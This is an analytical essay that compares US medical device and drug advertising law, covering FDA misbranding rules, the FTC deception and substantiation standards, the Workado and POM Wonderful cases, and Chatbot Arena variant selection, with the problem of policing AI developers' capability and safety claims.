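# What medical device advertising regulation teaches about policing AI capability and safety claims

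## What is being claimed, and who is supposed to check it?

In the United States, two federal agencies oversee what companies say about their drugs and medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical products before sale and polices their labeling. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition, polices advertising for most products, including medical ones. Both agencies have spent decades dealing with sellers who exaggerate what their products do and disclose too little about the risks. Developers of artificial intelligence now make similar statements about what their systems can do and how safe they are, and the FTC already polices some of those statements. It is less clear how much more of the medical rulebook could apply to AI.

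Two advertisements illustrate the kinds of claims at issue. *Benefits of Robotic Surgery*, a web page for patients of the Florida hospital group Orlando Health, lists "Less pain and scarring" first among its "demonstrated benefits." Workado, an Arizona software company, advertised until June 2024 that its AI Content Detector could tell human writing from machine writing with 98.3% accuracy, according to *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the FTC complaint behind a 2025 settlement.

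Both are capability claims, statements about what a product can do or how well it does it. Orlando Health also promises "less risk of complications." That is a safety claim, a statement about how unlikely a product is to cause harm or how well its maker controls the risk. An AI developer makes a safety claim when it says publicly that its model rarely helps people with dangerous requests. The categories can overlap, since a surgical tool that causes less bleeding is both better and safer.

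Sellers can make either kind of claim without spelling it out. The FTC explains this to businesses with an invented mouthwash. "ABC Mouthwash prevents colds" is an express claim. "ABC Mouthwash kills the germs that cause colds" contains an implied claim, because a reasonable reader will conclude that the product prevents colds, and the advertiser needs proof of that too. Orlando Health tells patients that researchers have published more than 10,000 peer-reviewed studies and reports examining the da Vinci robot. Taken literally, that describes only how much has been published, but many patients will take it to mean that the studies found the benefits on the list. The closest official parallel is an example in the FTC's *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, a 2022 staff document, in which a picture of a stack of medical journals in a weight-loss brochure likely implies clinical proof. The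 same staff advise anyone who makes a safety claim to disclose significant risks as well, and Orlando Health lists none.

Orlando Health credits its surgeons with "unparalleled expertise," which is probably puffery, the legal term for praise too vague for a reasonable buyer to rely on as fact. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) wrote that it generally does not pursue puffery, but it also described a case in which the defense failed. A company that sold television antennas had called its product an "electronic miracle" and argued that the phrase was puffery. The Commission disagreed because the phrase appeared among grossly exaggerated claims and would lead buyers to give them more credence. The defense is not available at all for a specific figure like 98.3%.

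The difference between a false claim and an unsupported one matters even more for AI. A false claim contradicts the facts, while an unsupported one was made without adequate evidence, even if it later turns out to be true. The FTC (1984) treats unsupported claims as unlawful because anyone who makes an objective claim implies having a reasonable basis for it, and buyers would rely on the claim less if they knew there was none. The Commission added that suing is often inappropriate once later evidence proves the claim true, so a seller who guessed right has still broken the law but may well not be sued. The FTC alleged that Workado's claim was both false and unsupported, since the company had taken its figure from tests on research abstracts and sold the tool mainly for marketing copy. An agency has to find out how well a product works to show that a claim is false, but it can start by asking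 for the seller's evidence to show that a claim is unsupported.

### Two agencies and a 1971 agreement

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a drug or device is misbranded if its labeling is false or misleading, and selling it is unlawful. The FTC Act bars unfair or deceptive business practices in general, and false advertisements for food, drugs, devices, services and cosmetics in particular. A misleading brochure for a medical device could break both laws, so in April and May 1971 the heads of the FTC and FDA signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* dividing the work, which replaced agreements from 1954 and 1958. The FTC is primarily responsible for the truth of advertising for foods, devices, cosmetics and nonprescription drugs. The FDA is primarily responsible for the labeling of all these products, and for both the labeling and advertising of prescription drugs. The agencies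 agreed to share information and to open separate cases against the same company only in "highly unusual situations."

The 1971 text does not distinguish between kinds of device. Congress did not give the FDA power to restrict the sale and use of particular devices until 1976. *Medical Advertising* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the FDA and the FTC adapted. Officials at both agencies told the auditors that they handle restricted devices the way they handle prescription drugs, so the FDA oversees advertising for products such as pacemakers and heart valves. A device becomes restricted through an FDA rule or as a condition of FDA approval, not simply because it requires a prescription. The FTC oversees advertising for contact lenses and dental aligners, for example, even though patients need a prescription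 for them.

| Product | Labeling | Advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription drugs | FDA | FDA |
| Nonprescription drugs | FDA | FTC |
| Restricted devices, such as pacemakers | FDA | FDA |
| Other devices, such as contact lenses | FDA | FTC |
| Software with no medical purpose, including most AI products | No FDA role | FTC |

The columns overlap more than they appear to. Labeling covers the label itself and any written, printed or graphic matter that accompanies the product, and the FDA has long read "accompanies" to include posters, pamphlets and brochures. A leaflet in a surgeon's waiting room might therefore be labeling, advertising or both. Richard Cleland, then an assistant director at the FTC, made that point to industry lawyers in slides included in Czaban, Cleland and colleagues (2018), *Promotional Compliance and Liability Risks Beyond the FDA*. He also reminded them that the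 1971 agreement confers no rights on businesses. A company cannot defend itself by arguing that the wrong agency acted against it, unless a statute supports that argument.

The FTC does not vet advertisements before they run, and it has power only over the claims used to sell a medical product, not over the product itself. Both the FTC and the FDA choose which cases to pursue, which their officials attributed to limited resources. GAO counted 255 FDA enforcement actions and 67 public FTC actions over device advertising from 2018 through 2022, including warning letters, in a market with millions of devices. FDA officials also told GAO that they generally do not act solely because an advertisement is false or misleading. They look for a violation closer to the FDA's core authority, such as promotion of a device for a use the agency has not approved. Much of the FDA's control over advertising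 therefore depends on an earlier decision about what the product is for.

### How the FDA ties a product to a purpose

With the da Vinci Surgical System, the robot in Orlando Health's advertising, a surgeon steers instruments inside the patient's body from a console. The robot is a useful case because its maker, Intuitive Surgical, has gone back to the FDA many times.

Intuitive has used the clearance route, in which the FDA clears a device after finding it "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. In July 2025 the FDA cleared a version of the da Vinci 5 with a new on-screen gauge that displays the force the surgeon is applying (FDA, 2025). The comparison device was the previous version of the same model, and Intuitive supported the request with software testing and an analysis of how surgeons would use the display. Some requests include stronger evidence. Intuitive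 ran a randomized controlled study to support an early clearance, according to Innolitics' *Intuitive Surgical Endoscopic Instruments, Intuitive Surgical Endoscopic Instrument Control System*, a consultancy's copy of an FDA file from July 2000. Even then, the FDA was judging only whether the device was as safe and effective as the ordinary endoscopic instruments and the earlier Intuitive system it resembled.

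For approval, unlike clearance, the FDA directly reviews evidence of the device's own safety and effectiveness, mostly for the highest-risk devices. The da Vinci did not need approval because the FDA accepted that it had a lawful predecessor. Without one, Intuitive would have faced a more demanding review. Sellers have an obvious reason to blur clearance and approval, and the FDA's 2025 letter to Intuitive cites a regulation under which a company misbrands its device if it presents clearance as official approval. Hospitals have been less careful about the distinction. Strong Health's *About Robotic Surgery*, another hospital page, describes the da Vinci as the first operative surgical robot "deemed safe and effective" by the FDA, which sounds much like approval.

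Intended use is the purpose a maker gives its product, and the FDA judges it largely from the maker's claims. In 2000 the da Vinci's cleared use was to help surgeons control instruments during abdominal keyhole procedures "such as cholecystectomy or Nissen fundoplication" (gallbladder removal and an operation for acid reflux). Innolitics' *Intuitive Surgical Da Vinci Surgical System, Model IS1000* shows that by June 2002 the list included removal of the prostate for cancer. Intuitive had to file again to add children, although Innolitics' summary of that submission mentions no change to the device. In the 2000 clearance, the FDA also assumed that the surgeon would be close to the patient, and it required Intuitive to return for a new review if a redesign changed that.

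Off-label means use or promotion outside what the FDA has cleared or approved. The FDA cleared the 2025 version of the da Vinci 5 for adults, so a surgeon who operated on a child with it would be using it off-label. Doctors may generally do that on their own judgment, but Intuitive, the manufacturer, may not freely advertise it because the FDA can treat the advertising as evidence of a new, uncleared intended use. Federal courts have limited the government's power to act against truthful off-label statements, and that dispute is still relevant to any plan to regulate claims about AI.

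Intuitive's cleared uses describe grasping, cutting and suturing in detail but do not mention pain, scarring or recovery time. Orlando Health's list of benefits goes well beyond those uses. Checking that list is harder than the table above suggests. The da Vinci went through FDA clearance, and the FDA's letter does not mark it as restricted, so the FTC appears to be responsible for its advertising. But the FTC Act mostly covers for-profit businesses, and many American hospitals are nonprofits, so state consumer protection law may be the main check on a hospital's own web page.

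### AI products arrive without a reviewed purpose

Even so, anyone who doubts the hospital's list can start with the product's statement of what it is for, which a regulator has usually reviewed before the product reaches the market. A general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, has no equivalent. People use the same system to draft letters, write software and ask about a rash, and no US agency approves a statement of its purpose. The FDA can regulate AI software, because the legal definition of a device includes software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating disease. Whether software meets that definition depends largely on the maker's own claims, so a developer that makes no medical claims will generally fall outside FDA regulation.

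Several medical rules depend on that missing statement. A product with no label cannot be promoted off-label, and the FDA officials who look for promotion of unapproved uses would have nothing to compare an AI advertisement with. The FTC's rules do not have this problem. FTC staff write in the agency's guidance that FTC law draws no bright lines between categories of health product. They ask what buyers will take an advertisement to mean and what evidence the seller holds, and they can ask this as easily about a chatbot as about a health product.

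They still need conditions of use to test a claim against. Workado sold a tool with one job, so the FTC could check the advertised accuracy against the kind of text its customers submitted. A company selling a model with thousands of uses can advertise the model's best test score and leave buyers to assume it will do as well on their own work. I think this is the hardest part of the comparison with medicine, and better enforcement alone would not fix it.

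It also matters who makes the claim. Developers train models and publish test results, other firms build products on those models, and resellers market products that someone else made. Workado was close to a pure reseller. Students in Norway had trained the model on research abstracts for an undergraduate thesis and posted their test results online. Workado put the model behind a website, charged $49 a month for unlimited use and wrote the advertisements. The advertised figure fairly described how the students' model did on academic text, but it became misleading when Workado applied it to a different use.

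Hospitals often repeat Intuitive's marketing in the same way. *Robotic Surgery Claims on United States Hospital Websites* examined 400 hospital websites in 2010 and found that 73% of those describing robotic surgery used images or text from the manufacturer. The FTC does not accept repetition as an excuse. It tells catalog sellers to ask manufacturers for proof before passing on their claims, and it expects advertising agencies to check the evidence independently.

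Buyers rely on these claims, and so do investors. The lawyers on Czaban and colleagues' panel warned that false product claims can lead to securities cases when they appear in a public company's filings. False claims can also harm people who never saw the advertisement. In the Workado complaint, the FTC gave the examples of a student wrongly accused of cheating and a journalist whose article an editor rejects, both because of a detector's result. Under the Commission's test, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer in a way that affects a choice about the product. The student made no such choice, so their protection depends on the FTC stopping the claim that persuaded the school.

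## Why do sellers overstate benefits and understate risks?

A seller gains from an exaggerated claim only if buyers cannot easily check it. People can try on clothes before buying them and judge a wine when they drink it, but surgery is harder to judge. A patient who recovers quickly from a robotic operation cannot know how quickly they would have recovered from an ordinary one, so even a good result does not show that the hospital's claims were true. In 1973, the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence goods" for products whose quality buyers cannot easily judge even after using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) lists medical treatment, repair services and software among the main examples.

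In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) showed how trade can collapse when sellers know more than buyers. In one version of the model, the quality of used cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times as much, so every car ought to change hands. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all cars sell at the same price. At a price of p, only the owners of cars worth p or less to them will sell. The average car on offer is then worth p/2 to its owner and 0.75p to a buyer, which is less than the price. This happens at every price, so nobody trades.

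Buyers in Akerlof's car market expect bad cars and refuse to overpay, so owners of good cars, who cannot prove their cars' quality, lose out. Akerlof therefore thought dishonesty does more harm by driving out honest business than by taking cheated buyers' money. Car owners learn a car's quality by driving it, but the buyer of a credence good may never learn its quality.

### Why silence should cost the seller

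The obvious remedy for honest sellers is to show buyers the evidence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, argued that once some sellers can do this, the rest have to follow. Suppose a seller offers a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller may say as little as they like but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples," a sensible buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Without a label, the buyer assumes the box is empty. Each seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

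Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a short proof. Sellers can always reveal everything, so none will let buyers underrate them. Buyers who understand sellers' motives are right on average, so if they underrate nobody, they can't overrate anybody either, and concealment gains the seller nothing. Lecture notes from MIT describe this result and Akerlof's as "roughly inverses," since hidden quality destroys the market in Akerlof's, while sellers disclose it voluntarily in Milgrom's.

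If this held in practice, regulators could concentrate on punishing lies. Grossman distinguished laws against fraud from laws that require sellers to disclose particular facts, and on this reasoning disclosure laws add little. Much of medical advertising law requires disclosure, so it matters how often Grossman's conditions hold.

Grossman's argument that sellers will voluntarily disclose their quality holds only if statements are inexpensive to make and easy to verify afterwards. A buyer can count apples, but Grossman noted that no one can easily verify a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world. When quality is hard to verify, he thought a warranty could inform buyers instead, provided that it covers an event whose probability depends only on the seller's quality. A car breakdown may meet that condition, but complications after surgery also depend on the patient and the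 surgeon, and a chatbot's mistakes depend partly on what people ask it.

Buyers also have to know that the seller is holding something back. Milgrom assumed they could detect this, and mentioned but did not explore the case where they cannot tell how much information the seller has. Buyers must also be suspicious enough of silence. Suppose products are equally likely to have a quality of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and buyers pay $1 for each point. If all buyers take silence to mean the worst, a silent seller gets $1, and everyone with a better product speaks up. If half of them assume a silent seller's product is average and would pay $3, a silent seller gets $2 on average, so the owner of the worst product profits by keeping quiet. If all buyers assume this, sellers of 1s and 2s both stay silent, and buyers pay $3 for products worth $1.50 on average.

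*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people are suspicious enough when information is withheld. In its laboratory game, a sender held private information and chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then had to act with or without it. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld closely tracked how they said they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

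So the senders had correctly judged that staying silent would benefit them. The game was simple, and the size of the effect may not carry over to real markets, but the need for feedback is a problem in medicine because patients have their gallbladder removed only once, and most never learn what the brochure left out. The players also knew that there was something to disclose, while many patients reading a hospital's list of benefits will not think to ask what is missing.

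### Strangers, rivals and intermediaries

Even buyers who distrusted every claim would do little about harms to other people, such as a student whom Workado's detector wrongly accuses. A school may care about false accusations, but the student suffers most of the harm, so the school has less reason to press the seller about error rates. Similarly, when an AI model helps a fraudster, the victim loses money, not the customer who bought the model, so the developer can say little about the risk and still make the sale.

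Competition can also discourage sellers from disclosing risks. If two products carry the same risk and only one seller mentions it, a trusting buyer will conclude that the candid seller's product is more dangerous. Each seller may be willing to disclose the risk if the others do, but none wants to go first. Hospitals competing for patients face a version of this problem. Competition lowers prices, and in an experiment by Dulleck and colleagues with 936 participants, it also produced the most trade. But it did not make the market more efficient when sellers were free to provide inadequate quality, because they often did.

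Many claims also reach the buyer through someone who did not make the product. When a hospital repeats the robot manufacturer's marketing, patients may well read it as the hospital's own medical judgment. These intermediaries weaken Grossman's argument, because a buyer can learn something from a seller's silence about the apples only if the buyer knows that the seller has counted them. The maker may not have to deal with buyers at all, and a hospital or software reseller may not know what the maker's unpublished tests found, in which case buyers learn nothing from its silence.

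### Studies that favor their sponsors

A seller can also influence the evidence before anyone writes an advertisement. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored drug and device studies with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favorable results on whether the product worked (95% confidence interval 17% to 37%) and 34% more likely to reach favorable overall conclusions. Their conclusions also matched their results less often.

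The review does not support the usual explanation, that companies run sloppy trials. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who got which treatment. But a company can influence a careful trial in other ways. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), a news report on the review, lists several that the reviewers had in mind, including how a company frames the question, which results it reports and how it words the conclusions. For example, a well-run trial can still mislead if it compares a new drug with a weak alternative.

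Companies may choose to test products that are likely to work, which would produce some of the pattern in these figures without any distortion, though Cochrane attributed the difference to industry bias. The evidence on risk is much weaker. Only four papers compared results on harms, and the estimate ranged from 36% less likely to nearly three times as likely to favor the sponsor. The review therefore supports the claim that sellers overstate benefits but leaves open whether they understate risks.

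### The best of many scores

AI developers can also choose which results to publish, and their selection is easier to quantify. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site's operators turn the votes into scores, and the larger the gap between two models' scores, the more often the higher-scoring model should win. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests and found that some developers had tested many unreleased variants of a model and made public only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Google tested 10 between January and March 2025, while academic labs tested none.

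Suppose a developer submits ten equally good variants. Each one's score is its true level plus some random error, because different users vote on different prompts. A single score has a 93.3% chance of landing less than 1.5 standard deviations above the true level (the standard deviation measures the typical size of the error). The chance that all ten do is 0.933 to the tenth power, or about one half. So the best score has about an even chance of beating the true level by at least 1.5 standard deviations, and on average it beats it by 1.54, even though the developer has improved nothing.

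How many points this is worth depends on how noisy the scores are. When Singh and colleagues submitted their own models, the margins of error were mostly around 21 points either way. If those are the usual 95% margins, the standard deviation is about 11 points.

| Equal variants tested | Expected error of the best score, in standard deviations | In points, if one standard deviation is 11 |
|---|---|---|
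| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to the leaderboard without telling its operators, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069. On the scale that chess ratings use, a 17-point lead means winning about 52% of contests. That is a small advantage, but the models' scores are so close together that four other models ranked between the two copies.

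Arena, the organization that runs the leaderboard, replied that the margins of error for the two copies overlapped and that the gap was ordinary noise. Arena was right about the gap, since two identical models with errors of this size would differ by about 12 points on average. But a developer who tests repeatedly and publishes only the best result benefits from that noise, so the reply does not answer the objection.

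Arena had a stronger case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain and put it at about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage but about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Those figures cannot both be right, since more variants should mean a larger gain. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending the leaderboard, objects that the result depends entirely on how widely Singh and colleagues chose to spread the scores. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new users vote on the released model. The table's figures are closer to Arena's than to 100, and they would fall further with more votes.

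Developers usually test variants that differ, though. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. Some of that gap probably reflects a real difference between the versions. Arena considers this kind of testing a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is fair if the version Arena's voters prefer is also better for everyone else, but Singh and colleagues found reason to doubt that it is. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while the benefit on other tasks was limited. Arena pointed out that the test uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge instead of human voters, so the gain on the leaderboard could be quite different.

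The two sides also disagreed about fairness. Arena said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It had helped test nine variants from Cohere, the AI company that employs several of the paper's authors. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, because Cohere competes with the companies the paper criticizes and Arena needs those companies to keep submitting models. Singh and colleagues wanted the operators to publish every score permanently. Arena instead promised that when a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, complained that Arena's first public response had skipped the main point, which was that vendors could pick one score and leave the rest unpublished.

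Milgrom's theory helps explain why the unpublished scores matter. In one version of the model, a buyer can take in only some of the seller's results. The seller reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer, who knows how many there were, assumes that the rest were no better. A leaderboard reader who knew that a score was the best of 27 could discount it similarly. Without that number, the reader cannot tell it from a score that a developer got on its only attempt. Publishing how many variants a developer tested would be much less intrusive than publishing every score, and it would remove much of the advantage of reporting only the best.

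### What the claims are worth

AI developers now stand to gain or lose a lot of money depending on how their products look. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold about $81 billion of shares in November 2026 and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. A claim about its models that changed that value by 1% would add or remove about $17.5 billion.

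Commercial figures can be as selective as test scores. In September 2026 news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at $70 billion a year. Axios corrected this in October, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. Sources said that someone had adjusted the higher figure to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Either method can be defended, but a reader who saw only the total could not have known which had been used, or that the choice changed the total by $20 billion.

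### Pressures toward candor

Several things restrain sellers, and the evidence is best for liability. Dulleck and colleagues ran their experiment in 16 versions, varying whether sellers had to provide adequate quality, whether they could charge for something they had not supplied, whether buyers could recognize a seller from earlier rounds, and whether sellers competed. The quality requirement mattered most, but the rules of the game made it impossible to break, so the experiment shows what liability could achieve if enforcement always worked. In practice, liability depends on an injured person noticing the harm, tracing it to the product and going to court, which is hardest for the credence goods where buyers most need protection. Courts are only beginning to test how well liability works for AI, in cases that include state claims that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety.

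Reputation made little difference in the same experiment. Dulleck and colleagues note that it did improve the market in earlier experiments on goods whose quality buyers discover after purchase. A programmer soon finds out whether an AI model writes code that runs, so a developer that exaggerates the model's coding ability risks losing customers. But hardly any customer will find out whether the model would help one user in a million to do something terrible. Reputation should therefore restrain claims about everyday usefulness much better than claims about rare dangers.

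Securities law adds another check, at least on what companies tell investors. Fraud rules cover private share sales as well, but a listed company like Anthropic must also publish regular audited accounts and describe the main risks to its business. Unlike most users, its shareholders have money at stake and lawyers to pursue it. But investors need to know about dangers to the company, which may not match dangers to the public. A harm that never leads to a lawsuit or a lost customer might not matter to them. It is too early to know whether Anthropic's listing will change how it describes its models.

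AI developers sometimes talk at length about the dangers of their products, which seems to contradict the argument that sellers understate risks. Some critics reply that these warnings are themselves advertising. A drug company that warns of liver damage gives people a reason not to buy the drug, but a developer that warns that its model could break into computer networks also tells customers that the model is very good with computers, and sounds more reluctant than if it had boasted.

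Some developers' warnings about their own AI may be advertising, but this is hard to test, because a developer that sincerely feared its technology would say the same things, and a developer can have both motives. The subject of the warning is a better clue. Talk of enormous future power makes the product look impressive, while admitting that the current model invents facts or fails a particular safety test gives buyers a reason to go elsewhere. Developers that were mainly advertising would say a lot about future power and little about current flaws. Regulators would not have to determine motive, because the FTC could treat a warning of enormous future power as an implied capability claim and ask for the evidence.

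## How do the FDA and the FTC decide that a medical claim is misleading?

The FDA's main rules on misleading claims are in section 502 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lists the ways a drug or device becomes misbranded. Federal law bars misbranded products from interstate commerce, so a false brochure can make it illegal to ship devices even if they work.

Under paragraph (a) of section 502, labeling must not be "false or misleading in any particular," so one false or misleading statement is enough to violate it, even if the rest are accurate. The FDA does not have to show that the statement changed anyone's decision or harmed a patient. Congress made an exception for economic information that drug companies give to insurers and to the committees that choose which drugs a health plan covers. To qualify, the information must relate to an approved use, rest on "competent and reliable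 scientific evidence," and conspicuously explain any material differences from the approved labeling. The FTC uses the same evidence standard for health claims.

Labeling can also mislead by leaving something out. *Labeling Requirements Misbranding* explains that, under section 201(n) of the Act, the FDA considers both what the labeling's words and design suggest and whether it fails to reveal material facts. A fact can be material because of what the seller has said. For example, a leaflet that promises a quick recovery may need to mention how often surgeons have to operate again. A fact can also be material because of what may happen to people who use the product normally, and the seller has to disclose such a fact even if it has made no promotional claims.

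Section 502 has separate paragraphs for the advertising that the FDA oversees. Paragraph (n) requires each prescription drug advertisement to carry the drug's generic name, its formula and a "brief summary" of its effectiveness, side effects and contraindications (circumstances in which a patient should not take it). In a magazine, this usually takes a page of small print. Television and radio advertisements have no room for that, so they must present the main risks in what the FDA calls a "major statement." They must also either include the summary or make adequate provision for people to obtain the full labeling, according to an FDA (2024) webinar for companies.

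Under the U.S. Code, a restricted device is misbranded if its advertising is false or misleading (paragraph (q)). Paragraph (r) requires the advertising to include a brief statement of the device's intended uses and its relevant warnings, precautions, side effects and contraindications. The generic name must also be at least half as large as the brand name, according to the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights. Neither paragraph applies to devices that the FDA has not restricted. A pacemaker advertisement therefore needs a statement of risks, but an advertisement for the da Vinci robot, which appears to be unrestricted, does not.

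### Fair balance

An advertisement for a prescription drug can mention every risk and still break the rules if it makes the risks hard to notice. *Prescription-drug advertisements*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a "fair balance" between information about a drug's effectiveness and information about its side effects and contraindications. An advertisement fails this test if it describes the benefits in greater scope, depth or detail than the law requires and does not balance them with a fair summary of the risks. The regulations also require FDA reviewers to consider presentation, including type size, contrast, headlines and white space. An advertisement could fail if a large headline gives the share of patients whose migraines stopped and a pale line at the foot of the page mentions liver damage, even if both statements are true.

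Television gives a company more ways to distract people from the risks. In a November 2023 rule, the FDA set standards for making the major statement "clear, conspicuous, and neutral," as Congress had required in 2007. Among other things, the company must show the risks on screen as text while the narrator reads them, and avoid sounds or images likely to interfere with viewers' understanding.

The rule does not set a ratio of risk information to benefit information, so reviewers must use judgment. It does not apply to devices. The nearest equivalent for a restricted device is the brief statement, which ensures that the risks appear but does much less to control how they are balanced against the benefits.

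### When a claim makes the product unlawful

A seller can also break the law with a claim that nobody has shown to be false. Suppose the FDA has cleared a laser for hair removal and its maker starts advertising the same laser as a scar treatment. Even if the laser works on scars, the FDA can treat this as promotion of a new intended use, and a major new use requires a new submission. If the maker has not filed one, the laser is misbranded under section 502(o), which covers devices sold without the required notice to the FDA. It may also be "adulterated," a legal term that includes devices that needed approval and never got it.

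The same reasoning can turn a food into a drug, because the Act defines a drug partly by its intended use. For example, fruit juice sold to treat heart disease can legally be an unapproved drug.

This gives the FDA a large practical advantage. It would need evidence about scars to prove that the scar claim is false, but it can prove that the claim goes beyond the clearance by comparing the advertisement with the clearance letter. The comparison is quick, which helps explain why FDA officials look for unapproved uses first.

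### From a letter to a prosecution

The FDA has several ways to respond, and it usually starts with the mildest.

| Tool | What happens |
|---|---|
| Untitled letter | FDA staff describe a violation and ask the company to stop |
| Warning letter | Officials describe a more serious violation, usually ask for a reply within 15 working days, and warn that court action may follow |
| Civil penalty | The agency seeks a fine after offering a hearing; this is available for many device violations and for misleading consumer drug advertisements |
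| Seizure | Government lawyers ask a federal court for power to take the misbranded goods |
| Injunction | A federal judge orders the company to stop selling the product or to change its conduct |
| Prosecution | The Justice Department charges the company or its managers with a crime |

The FDA can send letters on its own, but it needs the Justice Department to take a case to court. Prosecutors can win a misdemeanor conviction, which carries up to a year in prison, without proving that the defendant meant to break the law. The maximum rises to three years for repeat offenders and for people who intended to defraud or mislead.

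FDA reviewers mostly see drug promotion when the public does, because companies have to send the agency a copy at first use. Paragraph (n) generally prevents the FDA from requiring approval of drug advertisements in advance. Different submission rules apply to drugs with accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease on early evidence, such as shrinking tumors, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. While the FDA reviews the drug, the company must submit all the promotional material it plans to use in the first 120 days on the market. After that, it generally has to submit new material at least 30 days before using it. This advance check applies where the evidence is weakest and a confident advertisement could do the most harm. Device makers have no comparable routine duty to submit their advertisements.

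### The FTC's test for deception

Under the FTC's 1983 test, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material, meaning something likely to affect what they decide or do about the product. Section 502(a) does not require materiality, since labeling is unlawful if it is misleading "in any particular."

The FTC first considers the "net impression" that the whole advertisement leaves. A seller is responsible for any claim that a significant minority of reasonable consumers would take from the advertisement, whether or not the seller meant to make it. If the advertisement is aimed at a particular group, such as people with a terminal illness, the FTC considers how that group would read it.

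FTC law treats omissions much as section 201(n) does. FTC staff give the example of an energy drink with an ingredient that can significantly raise blood pressure when people consume it daily for a long time. The seller should disclose this risk even if the advertisement never mentions safety. Disclosures must be hard to miss, and they can't contradict the claim. In another staff example, an app store description promises to treat acne with flashing lights from a phone, then says in equally large type that the app is for entertainment only. The disclaimer does not help the seller because it contradicts the promise.

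### How much evidence is reasonable?

The FTC's demand for a reasonable basis dates from a 1972 case against the drug company Pfizer. The Commission still decides how much evidence is enough by weighing what lawyers call the Pfizer factors:

- the type of product
- the type of claim
- the benefit to consumers if the claim is true
- how easily the seller could develop evidence for it
- the consequences if the claim is false
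- the amount of evidence that experts in the field would consider reasonable

The FTC demands more evidence when a product affects health, when buyers cannot check the claim themselves, or when a false claim could lead someone to skip a better treatment. It may accept less evidence when research would be so expensive that consumers would otherwise never get useful information. FTC staff add that high research costs do not entitle a seller to make whatever claim it likes.

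The evidence a seller needs also depends on how it presents the claim. "Relieves headaches" is an efficacy claim and needs a reasonable basis under the Pfizer factors. "Clinically proven to relieve headaches" is an establishment claim, which suggests that science has settled the matter. It needs stronger evidence, enough to satisfy the relevant scientific community. If the seller cites specific evidence, such as two clinical trials, it must have exactly that evidence.

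For health claims, the FTC requires "competent and reliable scientific evidence." Experts in the relevant condition must have done the research objectively, using methods that their profession accepts as accurate. There must also be enough good evidence to support the claim in light of all the relevant research, so a seller cannot rely on one favorable study and ignore five unfavorable ones.

In 2022 guidance that replaced a 1998 guide, FTC staff wrote that health claims will generally need support from randomized controlled trials. Researchers in these trials assign people by chance to receive the product or a comparison, usually a placebo, so that any difference between the groups is likely to come from the product. Ideally, the trial is also blinded. Staff expect a result that is statistically significant and large enough to matter to patients. They distrust patterns found only by searching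 the data afterwards, and they do not accept customer surveys as evidence that a health product works.

FTC staff say observational studies, which follow people's existing habits without assigning them to groups, can be enough to support a claim when trials are not feasible and experts in the field accept such studies as a substitute. They give the example of a supplement claimed to preserve eyesight into old age, which would take at least ten years to test in a trial. Two large observational studies and a plausible biological mechanism could support that claim, provided there was no contrary evidence.

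### How many trials? The pomegranate juice case

The best-known dispute over this standard concerned pomegranate juice. By 2010 POM Wonderful, its owners and an affiliated company had spent more than $35 million on research, sponsoring over 100 studies. The company's advertisements suggested that its juice and supplements could treat, prevent or reduce the risk of heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. In *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC* (2015), Judge Srinivasan, writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., compared the research with the advertising in detail.

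| Research | Result | What POM told the public |
|---|---|---|
| Artery thickness, 19 patients, no placebo | Down by up to 30% with juice, up 9% without | "30% decrease in arterial plaque" |
| Artery thickness, two placebo trials of 73 and 289 patients | No significant difference overall | Nothing about either trial in its later advertisements |
| Blood flow to the heart, 45 patients, placebo trial | Better on one of three measures | A 17% improvement |
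| Prostate cancer, 46 men who had already had treatment, no comparison group | A marker of tumor growth took 54 months to double instead of 15 | The 54 months, without noting that the earlier treatment can have this effect |
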